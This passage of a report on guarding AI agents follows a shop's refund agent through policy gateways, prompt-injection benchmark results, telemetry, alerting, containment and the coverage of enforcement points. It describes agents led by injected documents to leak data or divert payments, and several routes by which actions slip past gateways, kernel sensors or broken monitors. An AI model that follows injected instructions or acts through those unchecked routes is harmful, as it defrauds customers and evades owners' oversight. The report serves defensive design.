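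The starting figures depend on how strictly one reads the policy. If a single "yes" from the customer can cover several changes, they fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, but the improvement is still large. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes with the gateway on. Even so, its single-attempt task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, though that gain could be due to chance. The share of tasks it completed in all three attempts rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, which is less likely to be due to chance.

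Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. In its banking tasks, attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without the gateway and never in 288 attempts with it. The gateway also blocked some legitimate work. Without attacks, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8% in banking, and from 90.5% to 14.3% in the workplace messaging app Slack. The main rule lets the agent write only to targets that the user has named, with an exception in banking for people the user has already paid. A messaging assistant often has to contact people or channels that it finds in what it reads. The shop's refunds are closer to banking, because the order already fixes where the money should go.

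These results come from the company that built NOMOS, which has published its rules but not its software. Its researchers also wrote the AgentDojo policies, because the benchmark has none.

### Rules that use the history of the task

Some requests are harmful only because of what came before them. Suppose the shop's agent opens a document from a customer, reads another customer's order, and then asks to send an email to an outside address. Each step may be permitted, but together they could mean that the model is following instructions in the document to leak the order.

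FORGE can refuse the email with one line of Datalog, a language for rules about data:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The monitor denies action `a` if `a` sends information outside and may depend on both untrusted and sensitive material. FORGE tracks these dependencies in a graph of the task. Each message, tool call and result links back to the earlier events that may have influenced it, and the labels "tainted" and "secret" spread along the links. The email depends on the model's latest reply, which depends on everything in the prompt, including the document and the order. The email therefore gets both labels, and the monitor denies it. A similar rule can deny a protected action unless the history contains an approval.

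The graph conservatively links each reply to every earlier message in the prompt, even those that didn't affect it. A rule against any refund that untrusted text may have influenced would block all of the shop's refunds, because each one starts with a customer's message.

Palumbo and colleagues measured this trade-off on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Every agent in the comparison received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results. With the reminder alone, the agent completed 83.7% of tasks when nobody attacked it, and attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time. A strict rule against consequential actions after reading untrusted content cut attack success to 0.6%, but task completion fell to 33.2%. With a more selective policy, which checked where each action's target came from and whether the user had asked for the action, attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time and task completion was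 62.5%. The selective policy gave almost as much protection as the strict rule and reduced task completion much less, though still by about 21 percentage points.

All three systems have results on the airline part of τ²-bench:

| System | Agent model | Task success without rules | Task success with rules | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four hand-written rules | gpt-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% | No figure, but no model calls |
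| NOMOS | Gemma 4 26B | 39.2% | 47.6% | 3 microseconds on average |
| FORGE | Average of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.7% | 81.5% | 0.19 milliseconds (median, at the monitor) |

The simulated customers also differed, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. FORGE's average also combines mixed results, with GPT-5.2 improving from 63.0% to 77.5% and Gemini falling from 82.5% to 81.0%.

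On retail tasks, none of the three clearly improved task success. Reddy and colleagues point out that many retail tools already enforce their own conditions, so a gateway often repeats a check the tool would have made. The shop should expect a gateway to help most with tools that don't check these conditions themselves.

A customer would not notice any of these delays. A refusal can add more delay than the decision itself, because the agent has to find another way to proceed. In a drug-safety system that Palumbo and colleagues tested, average run time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, mainly because agents had to obtain an approval and try again.

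### Judgement by a model

A fixed rule cannot tell whether a complaint plausibly describes a cracked kettle, but a language model can try to. Yu and colleagues compared their gateway, which uses fixed rules, with a language model that read the whole conversation before each change to the database. Task success did not differ significantly, but the average conversation took 37.1 seconds with the model and 21.3 with the gateway. A locally run model did significantly worse than the fixed rules.

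*Think Before You Act* (2026) combines the two approaches. Code checks facts in the tool records, and a model estimates the probability that the conversation meets each remaining condition. The system objects to an action if the code finds a violation or the model gives a necessary condition a probability of 5% or less. On telecom support tasks, the rate of success in all three runs improved for all eight agents, but on airline tasks it improved for four and fell for two. After two objections, the agent's next proposal goes ahead without a check. That may be reasonable for catching honest mistakes, but it is a poor defence against an attacker, because an agent that keeps proposing a bad refund will eventually be able to issue it.

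*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a more limited role. The model only fills in fixed fields, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, and rules then make the decision. The model can still fill in a field wrongly, but a reviewer can find that mistake in the record more easily than a mistake in a general verdict of "safe".

Many commercial products use a guardrail classifier, a model that scores text or actions as safe or unsafe. Its error rates can look excellent and still cause trouble, because attacks are rare. Suppose an agent makes one million tool calls, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that detects 95% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones gives:

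- 0.95 × 100 = 95 true alerts
- 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alerts

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. Half of the alerts would be real if the false positive rate were about one in 10,500. The firewall in Milliman's test had a 4% false positive rate, which would produce about 40,000 false alerts.

If the classifier blocks the calls it flags, roughly 10,000 legitimate actions fail. If all the malicious calls are $60 refunds, blocking them prevents at most $5,700 of losses, which is too little to justify that many failures. If the classifier only logs alerts, it doesn't block any legitimate actions, but reviewing the alerts at two minutes each would take about 336 hours, and the malicious refunds would go out in the meantime. Adding more classifiers helps only if they make different mistakes.

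The same classifier does much better during an attack. If 200 of 1,000 calls in one night are malicious, it gives 190 true alerts and eight false ones. The shop could therefore log the scores in normal times and start blocking when alerts suddenly rise. It could also show the score to the employee who reviews refunds above $50. Before blocking anything, the shop should run the classifier in shadow mode, logging its decisions without enforcing them, to find out how many honest customers the classifier would have turned away.

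Fixed rules can also raise false alarms, as the baggage rule shows. But a bad fixed rule makes the same mistake every time, so it is easier to find and correct.

### Permitted harm, faulty rules and tired reviewers

A gateway cannot stop a harmful action that its policy permits. In the banking test, NOMOS blocked every payment to the attacker's account. In 8 of the 288 attempts, however, the agent diverted the payment to someone the account holder had paid before. The policy allowed this, although the account holder had not asked to send the money. With a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, this happened in 11 of 140 attempts and moved $41,250 in total, none of it to the attacker.

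The rules themselves can also be faulty. In NOMOS, the model turned a sentence telling staff to identify the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had been identified, including the two tools that identify customers. The automatic checks caught this error. When Yu and colleagues switched all the checks off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

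Another faulty rule passed the automatic checks. The written policy told agents to confirm that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations and seeing that the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs. The shop can likewise replay a month of past refunds against a new rule before enforcing it.

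Replaying old conversations is less likely to reveal a missing rule, because a missing rule causes no refusals. The retail rules in NOMOS had no condition on where a refund should go. That omission and one other accounted for 21 of the 40 violations that got through. The shop's own rule doesn't specify a destination either, which is safe only if the payment tool always refunds the original card.

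Approval holds bring in human judgement, but people get tired of reviewing, a problem known as approval fatigue. If 300 of the shop's weekly refunds exceed $50 and three of those are false, the employee sees 99 honest requests for every false one and may soon approve them all without reading. Raising the threshold to $80 would mean fewer reviews, but the $60 kettle would no longer get one. A better first step is to give the employee evidence that the model did not write, such as a photograph of the damage and the customer's refund history.

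Strict consent rules add to the workload. In NOMOS, the requirement for fresh customer confirmation caused 61% of refusals in the airline test and 84% in the retail test. Letting one approval cover a group of related changes would reduce interruptions, but it would also make it easier to approve a bad change along with the good ones.

### When the gateway fails

The gateway can crash, lose its connection to the order system or take too long to answer. When that happens, a gateway that fails open lets requests through, and one that fails closed refuses them. Reddy and colleagues made their gateway fail open when a rule caused an error, so that bugs in the rules would not block legitimate work. That is sensible in a benchmark, but in a real shop it would give attackers a reason to make the gateway fail.

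Whether the gateway fails open or closed should depend on the action. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists fail-closed execution among the protections for irreversible actions, such as deleting or sending something. The shop's email tool clearly belongs in this group. Refunds should also fail closed, since an honest customer loses little by waiting an hour, while a gateway that fails open could let fraudulent refunds through all night. Delivery-date lookups for logged-in customers could reasonably fail open, provided the order system itself restricts customers to their own orders.

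The gateway is also an attractive target. In Red Hat's design, it has access to the key that signs tool permissions, the secret for exchanging access tokens, and a token for the store that holds users' credentials for outside services. Each tool server receives only what it needs, which limits the damage if one is compromised, but an attacker who controls the gateway could use all of these credentials. In the shop, they could send refund requests directly to the payment system without having to persuade the model, and write false approvals into the log.

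The formal guarantees do not cover this case, because Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker cannot modify the enforcement layer, and Palumbo and colleagues treat their monitor and enforcement code as trusted. The shop therefore needs some protection outside the gateway. It can set a daily refund limit with the payment provider, under an account that the gateway cannot change, and copy the logs to a system where the gateway can add entries but not edit them. It should also review updates to the gateway as carefully as changes to the payment system, because a malicious update would have access to the same credentials.

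## Runtime telemetry, detection and response

The gateway forwards the $18 refund for the mug once the request passes three checks, but the claim could still be false, or the person making it might not be the real customer. Runtime telemetry records the message, where the money went and what else happened that day, so that the shop has evidence of either problem and can act on it.

### Where the records come from

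The harness is the most complete source of telemetry. It can save every prompt, reply, tool call and result, so an investigator can see what the agent had read before it requested a refund. It may also save the model's written reasoning, which is a useful clue but doesn't prove why the model acted.

The gateway's log adds its decisions, including refused requests, which leave no mark in the payment system.

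The operating system can record which files a program opened, which other programs it started and which network addresses it contacted. These records matter most for agents that run commands, since one command can do many things. They are also useful to the shop, whose harness should reach the payment system only through the gateway. A direct connection would mean that something had bypassed the gateway.

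The payment, order and mail services keep their own audit logs. These logs are the best evidence that money moved or an email went out, because neither the model nor the harness writes them.

An investigator usually needs several of these sources. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system at Uber, where conventional endpoint detection could record that an agent had written a file but not the prompt that led to it. Uber's sensor reads the conversation files that coding assistants store on employees' computers, and links each prompt to the reasoning, tool calls and results that followed. If an employee asked for a summary of a ticket and the agent then read login keys and contacted a website, the combined record would show that the agent's actions didn't match the request. The system ran for more than ten months, reached over 7,200 machines and processed more than 10,000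 sessions a day. Li and colleagues argue that a gateway alone would capture too little, because tool calls usually reach it without the original prompt or the reasoning.

*AgentSight* (2025) collects similar evidence from the operating system. It uses eBPF, which runs small, pre-checked programs inside the system's core, to capture the agent's encrypted traffic and its system calls (requests to open a file or a connection, for example). Because these sensors sit outside the harness, they should still work if the harness is faulty or its log is incomplete.

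### A refund that looks harmless step by step

Suppose someone logs in to a customer's account, reports that the mug in order 4431 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's payment tool pays refunds to whichever card is on the account. The records might look like this:

| Time | Source | Record | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | Harness | Customer reports a broken mug | Trace T-82 |
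| 14:02:09 | Order service | Order 4431 read: one mug, $18, no earlier refund | T-82, call 1 |
| 14:02:14 | Gateway | $18 refund allowed | T-82, call 2 |
| 14:02:15 | Payment provider | $18 paid to a card added at 13:58 | Refund R-5520 |
| 14:02:21 | Mail service | Confirmation sent to an address added at 13:59 | T-82, call 3 |

Mugs break, cards expire and people change their email address, so no single event is suspicious. Together, the events suggest that someone has taken over the account and is collecting money without the owner's knowledge. The gateway allowed the refund because its rule checks the customer, the price and the amount, but not the age of the card.

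To join the records, the harness creates the identifier T-82 when the message arrives and attaches it to every tool call. The gateway and the services copy it into their own logs. Like the customer's identity, the identifier should not come from the model. In this example the payment provider has no field for it, so the harness saves the refund number that the provider returns, R-5520, and the shop uses that number to link the provider's record to the others. Operating-system events typically carry a process number instead, so the harness must also log which process handled which task.

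Some patterns appear only across tasks. If the same card has received refunds from eleven other accounts, each trace may look normal by itself. The shop therefore needs to search by card, address and device as well as by trace.

Records of earlier steps can also help prevent attacks. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into it and then uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, so checking each command separately cannot distinguish them. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, uses system calls to infer where data has moved, and discards the result if it breaks a policy. In tests on two sets of coding tasks, it blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope excluded attacks involving systems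 Tether could not trace, such as databases, and attacks that broke no rule about data flow. Tether does a gateway's job because it decides before a command takes effect, but it relies on the same kind of sensor as a monitoring product.

### From a record to an alert

A detection rule describes a known pattern. In an invented notation, one for the refund above might read:

```
alert if one trace contains
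  a refund to a card added in the past hour
  and an email to an address added in the past hour
```

An anomaly score instead measures how far a task departs from normal. It might use the number of tool calls per customer message, the size of refunds or the time of day. The score can detect fraud that no rule describes, but it will also rise when a bad batch of kettles leads to a hundred honest complaints in one morning.

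*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) trained classifiers to distinguish attacked agent sessions from normal ones using the text of tool arguments and results. On one dataset, a method based on decision trees detected 92.7% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1% of normal ones. On another dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, it detected 64.3% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 27.4% of normal ones.

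The better result may somewhat overstate how well the classifier detects attacks. All the attacks in that dataset targeted one language model, while the normal sessions came from eight, so the classifier could have learned partly to recognise that model's style. A neural network detected only 37% of attacks that changed just the arguments of a tool call, compared with 87% of those that changed both arguments and results. A false damage claim at the shop could be even harder to detect, because even the arguments may look normal.

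In Uber's system, a language model does a quick check and passes anything doubtful to a slower agent, which can inspect the tool's source code, look up known attacks and consult company policy. The agent's work resembles triage, in which an analyst decides whether an alert is real and how urgent it is.

| Test | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, benchmark based on Uber's records | 67% of 42 | 0 in 260 harmless tasks |
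| Li and colleagues, AgentDojo | All | 3 in 93 tasks |
| Zavrak, RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% of normal sessions |
| Zavrak, ATBench | 64.3% | 27.4% of normal sessions |

Li and colleagues favoured few false alarms over catching every attack, because each alarm at Uber starts an expensive investigation. As a result, a third of the attacks in their own benchmark went undetected. With only 42 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from roughly 52% to 79%. There were no false alarms in 260 tasks, which by the 3/n rule is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, or up to 115 false alarms a day at 10,000 daily sessions. At the same volume, Zavrak's two false-alarm rates would produce about 710 and 2,740 a day. Reviewing 710 alarms at five minutes each would take about 59 hours of work every day.

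The detectors also act at different times. Zavrak's classifier classifies a session only after it ends, which is adequate for an audit but too late to interrupt the session. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a system that checks a task as it runs and halts it before the next step if it finds an anomaly.

### Containment, repair and evidence

Once an alert seems credible, the shop needs a response strong enough to stop the harm without shutting out honest customers. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system of graded responses for agents on high-performance computers. The system slows an agent down for a minor violation, cuts off its access to shared files for a moderate one and suspends its job for a severe one. For a critical violation, it ends the job and revokes the agent's credentials. The shop could start by holding all refunds in one session for approval, and suspend the refund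 tool everywhere only if several accounts show the same pattern.

Stopping the session ends the loop in the harness, but queued requests may still go through. Revoking the payment credential is more reliable because the payment provider enforces it, even if the harness is no longer trustworthy. However, if every session shares one credential, revoking it stops refunds for all customers. Giving each session its own short-lived credential avoids this. A checklist in *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, combines revocation with blocking outgoing traffic and freezing queues.

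The same checklist recommends saving a snapshot of the agent's environment, along with its conversation history, its memory and logs that reveal any tampering. The shop should do this before it restarts or deletes anything, since a restart may destroy evidence of how the attack worked. It can then cancel refunds the provider has not yet paid out, restore the old card and email address on the account, and contact the real customer, but it cannot recall the confirmation email.

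Someone also has to decide when to restore access. In *Beyond Zero* (2026), which deals with security inside companies, users can lift some restrictions by passing a further check, but only the security team can lift others, and it might first interview the user and their manager. The shop could clear up many false alarms quickly by asking customers to confirm a new card through their old email address.

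*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) automates much of this work. After each tool call, the agent checks whether an incident described in a written rule has occurred. If it has, the agent repairs the damage with its own tools, ends the task, and then drafts a new rule to block similar plans. In tests on agents that write code, operate computers or act in a physical or simulated environment, the system detected over 90% of incidents, and its repairs and new rules succeeded over 95% of the time. However, the agent judges and repairs its own actions, so it may miss an incident if an attacker has misled it. A separate component should therefore be able to revoke the agent's credentials.

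### How much happens before containment

The number of actions an agent can take before containment is its rate of action multiplied by the total delay:

exposure = actions per minute × (collection + detection + triage + containment time)

Suppose the agent performs 30 actions a minute, and the shop needs five minutes to collect the records, one to detect the problem, twelve for an employee to read the alert and two to revoke the credential. In those 20 minutes, the agent performs 600 actions. If each false refund takes three actions (a lookup, a refund and an email), the agent issues 200 refunds. At $50 each, the most the gateway allows without approval, the shop loses $10,000.

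If the detector suspended the refund tool automatically, it would eliminate the twelve minutes of triage and reduce the loss to $4,000, but every false alarm would interrupt refunds for honest customers. A cap of ten refunds an hour would cut the loss to $500 even with the full delay, though it would hold up legitimate refunds on busy days.

Waiting for telemetry to be collected can account for most of the delay between an agent's action and the response. Uber's sensor runs once an hour, so an agent taking 30 actions a minute could take up to 1,800 before the next collection. That schedule suits investigation better than containment, and Uber uses separate inline checks to block serious credential leaks. The system in *Attestation is All You Need* checks once a second, and its median detection time was about half a second in a small test of four attacks. If containment were equally quick,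 an agent that acts every two seconds could be stopped before its next action.

But even immediate detection comes after the first harmful action. It works well against harm that accumulates in small, reversible steps, such as a run of false refunds or excessive use of a paid service. It is a poor defence when one action does most of the damage, such as emailing the customer database to a stranger, making a very large payment or deleting the only copy of the order records. Such actions must be refused or held for approval before they run.

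A delay can sometimes move an action from the second group to the first. If the shop keeps outgoing emails in a queue for 30 minutes, a detector that needs 20 minutes can stop them before anyone receives them. The shop still has to make sure the agent cannot release the emails early.

### The argument for system-wide monitoring

In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that monitoring fills a gap left by testing and guardrails. They assume that no complex software is free of defects and that language models add failures developers cannot rule out by proof, so owners should expect compromises in normal operation. Red teaming happens at intervals and covers only the attacks that testers thought of. Guardrails judge particular inputs, outputs or sequences of actions, so they can miss an attack spread over several parts of an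 application. Better model training reduces errors but does not eliminate them. They conclude that only continuous records from the whole application can reveal what gets past all of these measures.

The paper matches 14 threat categories with the records that could expose them. The records include changes to an agent's long-term memory, the number of tool calls that one message causes, and the share of high-impact actions taken without approval.

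The two hundred false claims under the shop's refund limit show that the gap is real. Monitoring can fill it, but so can controls that look beyond a single request and still act before the harm. FORGE's rules use the history of a task, and a daily cap at the payment provider counts refunds across all tasks. In one of their own examples, Zhang and colleagues say that a payment far above the usual amount should trigger immediate blocking, which is a gateway's job.

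The case for monitoring is stronger when evidence arrives late, such as a complaint from the real account holder a week after the refund, or when nobody thought to write a rule. The paper argues a position without reporting measurements, so its argument also depends on whether an owner can monitor well enough at an acceptable cost.

Delay limits the benefit, as the exposure calculation shows. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model to inspect every step slows an application, and they recommend running simple fixed checks first and using a model for doubtful cases. They also accept that stricter detection produces more false alarms, which the measured rates above suggest is a serious problem.

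Privacy is harder to reconcile with good detection. When Zavrak used only metadata, such as the names of tools and the length of their results, the detector scored a random attacked session above a random normal one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the text of the arguments and results, it did so 92% of the time. The shop therefore can't expect the detector to work as well if it leaves customers' words out of its records.

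Those records can leak sensitive data. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel agent that books a flight correctly while its log stores the customer's full card number and security code. The shop should never store the security code, and can replace the card number with a code computed from it with a secret key before saving the record. The same card always produces the same code, so the detector can still link refunds to that card. The shop should also restrict access to the logs and record who reads them.

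Storage costs depend on what the shop saves. The harness resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so each saved prompt repeats the earlier ones. If each of 20 steps adds 5 kilobytes, saving every prompt in full takes 1,050 kilobytes, while saving only the additions takes 100. For 10,000 sessions a day, the daily totals are 10.5 gigabytes and 1 gigabyte. Analysis is likely to cost more than storage, and Li and colleagues say that running a language model on every event at Uber's scale is prohibitively expensive.

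Despite these drawbacks, the argument still holds for failures the shop did not predict. The shop needs monitoring to discover those, and should still use fixed limits for the failures it can predict.

### Monitors that stop receiving evidence

A monitor can also run normally without receiving the evidence it needs. In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) looked for this problem in public fixes to software frameworks for building and protecting AI applications. In some cases, the monitor did not read the part of the data that contained the evidence. In others, a detector correctly flagged the evidence, but the framework did not pass the result to the component that should have acted on it. Other monitors relied on the wrong one of two descriptions of an event, or did not cover a newly supported kind of input.

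Liao compared the version just before each repair with the repaired version. A test placed a known, harmless marker only in the affected part of the data, then checked whether the monitor received it and, where relevant, whether the intended action followed. Liao counted a case only if the earlier version failed, the repaired version passed, and there was evidence that the developers had intended the protection to apply.

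Liao confirmed 18 cases in 11 groups of projects. In 14 of them, the failure reached an enforcement decision, such as whether to block content or stop a tool call. The other four affected the evidence available to a later check or an observer. In nine of the 18 cases, protection should already have covered the affected path. Eight involved newly supported inputs or other new paths, and one fit neither category.

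The study shows that an application can appear healthy while its protection is disconnected. Ordinary functional tests passed in all five cases that Liao examined more closely. The study does not show that updates broke working monitors, because no case includes an earlier working version. It also cannot show how common the problem is, because Liao chose cases that were practical to reproduce. A later review of 300 recent proposed code changes, 186 of which developers had accepted, confirmed one more case and left three unresolved.

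Liao proposes keeping the marker tests permanently as "canary contracts" and running them as the software changes. After every update to the harness, the gateway or the monitor, the shop could have its agent refund $18 in the isolated copy to a test account with a newly added card and email address. The test passes only if all the records arrive under one trace, the alert fires and the refund tool is suspended for that session. A smaller daily test on the live system, using an account that can't receive real money, would help the shop tell whether a day without alerts means that nothing suspicious happened or that the monitor is broken.

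## What each enforcement position can check

A gateway can check only the requests that reach it. If a program on the agent's server opened its own connection to the payment provider, the gateway could not apply the shop's refund rule to it, however well the rule was written. A control's coverage, meaning the share of an agent's possible kinds of action that it can check, depends mainly on where the control sits.

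### Four places for a check

A gateway sits on the network between the agent and its tools. The harness can apply its own permission checks before it runs a tool. A separate policy engine can run inside the agent's process, at the point where the harness hands over a tool call. A control can also sit in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to open a file, start a program or make a network connection.

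*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) compares what these positions can read and how much unrelated activity they pick up. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) makes a similar comparison and includes the work needed to install each one. AARM is a specification proposed by an independent researcher, so its ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Position | What it can read | Unrelated activity | Cost of deployment |
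|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The full content of tool calls routed through it, but the user's original request only if the harness passes it on | Little | New tool addresses and an extra service to run |
| Harness | Tool name, arguments and the session so far | Little | Settings, if the harness has such checks |
| Policy engine in the agent's process | Arguments, and more of the session with deeper integration | Little | Changes to the agent's code, to be maintained as the harness changes |
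| Kernel | Files, network addresses and programs, but not tool names or sessions | A lot, from other programs on the machine | Administrator access to the agent's machine and a compatible kernel |

A gateway that reads arguments can distinguish a $6 refund from a $6,000 one. A typical kernel control records the same refunds as two encrypted connections to one address, although AgentSight shows that extra sensors can recover the text. If another program contacts the payment provider directly, the kernel control can record the connection, but the gateway receives nothing.

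The two papers disagree about what a policy engine can read. Toyoda and colleagues list only argument values, while Errico expects code inside the agent to have the original request, the conversation and the agent's memory. Errico's description fits better, because FORGE, which Toyoda and colleagues class as a policy engine, bases its decisions on the history of the whole task.

Errico rates the effort of integrating a kernel control as "none", because the agent's code stays the same, but Toyoda and colleagues consider the kernel the more demanding choice, because the control has to run on the same machine as the agent. Their own tests support this, since the kernel control ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions they tried. Mistakes can also affect the whole machine. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) warns that if a blocking rule takes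 effect before the software has set which programs it applies to, it will briefly apply to all of them. On a shared server, that could include the shop's order database.

Speed is less of a concern. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system added 1.9% to the running time of a recorded agent workload and at most 8.4% to that of a demanding software build. Microsoft (2026) says the policy engine in its Agent Governance Toolkit makes at least 99% of its decisions in under 0.1 milliseconds. These figures come from the systems' developers.

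### Fifteen kinds of action

guardscope is a framework for measuring coverage. Its creators listed 15 kinds of action that an agent can take, based on how real harnesses work, and worked out which of them eight designs would check. An action is "checked" if it passes a point where the control makes a decision. It is "prevented" if something outside the policy, such as a network block, stops it. If neither happens, it is "bypassed".

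The table shows the expected results for four of the eight designs. "Depends" means the result varies with how the owner has connected the parts.

| Kind of action | Gateway for remote tools | Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | Harness checks | Kernel, in principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that works only in the harness's memory | No | No | Yes | No |
| System operation by the harness process itself | No | No | No | Yes |
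| Program that ends within the tool call | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Program that outlives the tool call | No | No | No | Yes |
| Direct network connection | No | Prevented | No | Yes |
| Contact with a helper service on the same machine | No | No | No | Yes |
| Call to a remote tool server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a tool server run as a child program | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a tool server over another local channel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
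| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Delegation to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Job handed to a scheduler | No | No | No | Depends |
| Effect of model output without a tool call | No | Depends | No | Yes |
| Protocol request other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request from a tool server to the harness | No | No | No | Yes |
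| **Kinds checked** | **1** | **3** | **5** | **13** |

Of the other four designs, a bare harness checks nothing. A gateway for remote tools combined with a network block checks one kind and prevents another. A policy engine in the agent's process gets the same results as the harness's own checks, and so do harness checks combined with a plain gateway.

A low count can be acceptable for the shop. Its order, payment and mail tools are all remote, so the one kind that a plain gateway checks includes every refund the agent is supposed to issue. The other 14 kinds matter only if the agent's environment allows them. A coding agent routinely starts programs and writes files, so much more of its activity happens outside the gateway. This is a concern because gateways formed the largest group when Toyoda and colleagues classified existing products and research systems.

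Five kinds of action bypass every enforcement design above the kernel, even when gateways, harness checks and policy engines are combined: system operations by the harness process itself, programs that outlive a tool call, contact with local helper services, jobs handed to a scheduler, and requests from a tool server to the harness. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining such designs gives more detail about each action but does not cover any more kinds of action.

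That is right for the five and for the one combination they tested, in which the gateway examined tool calls that the harness had already checked. But it is too strong as a general rule, because according to their own table, harness checks together with the stricter gateway design would check five kinds and prevent a sixth. The table also marks two kinds as "depends" for a plain gateway but as bypassed when the same gateway is combined with harness checks, which is hard to explain.

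### What the controls checked in practice

guardscope first examines a control's source code and predicts which kinds of action it can check, citing the relevant files for each prediction. It then runs the control and compares the control's log with an independent record from Tracee, a sensor in the kernel. The control therefore cannot earn credit simply by logging that it checked something.

The test consists of 15 actions, which cover four of the 15 kinds: calls to remote tool servers, calls to tool servers run as child programs, system operations by the harness process, and direct network connections. Seven of the actions are tool calls. The other eight make network connections, start programs, write files or access credentials. The software replays the same actions each time without a language model, so differences between runs can't come from a model's choices.

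Before each measurement, the software sends an action that the policy forbids. It continues only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal. During the test, a refusal counts only if the kernel record shows that the action didn't happen.

Toyoda and colleagues used the enforcement module of Microsoft's toolkit for most of the gateway designs. Without a network block, the module checked only the calls to remote tool servers. Adding the block also made the two direct network connections fail. Together, the harness's own checks and a gateway covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions went ahead without any decision.

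ActPlane also checked seven of the 15 actions, all of which the harness checks had missed. It allowed six and refused one, stopping a program as it started. It missed all seven tool calls and one direct network connection. Together, the harness checks and ActPlane covered every action except that connection, which the network block stopped in a separate run. Nobody has tested all three together, but these results are a good argument for combining controls in different positions.

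They are much weaker evidence for the kernel's 13 kinds. According to the table, a kernel control can check calls to both types of tool server, but the only one tested checked neither. Toyoda and colleagues explain that a kernel control covers only the operations to which its developers have attached a check, so 13 is an upper limit for the position. The run supports that limit for system operations by the harness and, in part, for direct network connections. A buyer should ask which operations a product covers.

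The results for the other 11 kinds, including every "depends", come from analysis alone. The list itself came out of discussions with two language models, which proposed and reviewed candidates, and their agreement doesn't rule out a sixteenth kind. The results seem to depend more on position than on the harness, since two independently written harnesses gave identical counts with the plain gateway.

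By itself, the kernel record cannot connect an operation to a particular tool call or separate the agent's programs from others on the machine, and it does not contain the data a program sent. Toyoda and colleagues stress that they measured coverage and not security. A gateway that checked every refund would get the highest score for refunds even if it approved them all.

Toyoda and Leung work at Vulcan Research, part of AIFT in Singapore, and Toyoda is also at Keio University in Japan. Bhuvaneswari works in India for the bank Standard Chartered. AIFT sells vulnerability assessment and red teaming for generative AI, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025), so it benefits from evidence that other companies' controls have gaps. But AIFT made none of the controls in the test, and a vendor who disputes a result can repeat the measurement because the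 software is public.

### Checked actions with unseen effects

Even a checked action can have effects that the control doesn't detect. guardscope counts a program that ends within a tool call as checked by the harness, because the harness decided on the call that started it. That decision may give little information about what the program then does.

Zheng and colleagues measured the difference with 190 recorded agent sessions, of which 114 broke a rule. Three controls that judge tool calls detected between 34% and 40% of the violations, and ActPlane detected 77%. All four controls did about equally well when the tool call itself broke the rule, and ActPlane's advantage came mainly from violations inside programs that the agent had started. ActPlane made the wrong decision in 18 of the 76 harmless sessions, nearly always because a rule was too broad.

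Enforcement in the kernel has the opposite weakness, because it can't check the many rules that depend on meaning. Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 software projects. ActPlane could enforce only the 45% that concerned events, such as running a command or running tests before saving a change. Another 38% required reading file contents, and 17% were about reasoning or style.

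Another test of ActPlane used 361 office and personal-assistant tasks. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. The 28 it missed involved harmful messages, harmful text in files, or changes inside a separate service such as a database. The shop's refunds resemble those service changes because they happen inside the payment provider's systems. A kernel control could keep the agent to approved programs and network addresses, but the shop would still need the gateway to check the refund amount.

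### Agents inside other companies' software

In the examples so far, the shop has controlled the machine, the harness or the network, but it controls none of these if it switches on an agent inside software that another company runs. Such an agent uses the product's own features, data and permissions. The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) gives examples from Salesforce, Slack, Microsoft 365 and Workday. If the shop kept its customer records in one of these products, an agent there could change a customer's email address without sending anything through the shop's gateway.

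The article claims that most agents never go through a gateway their owner controls. It gives no count, but the underlying point doesn't depend on one. Errico also concludes that a customer's gateway, added code and kernel sensor can't reach such agents, so the vendor has to provide a place for the customer's checks.

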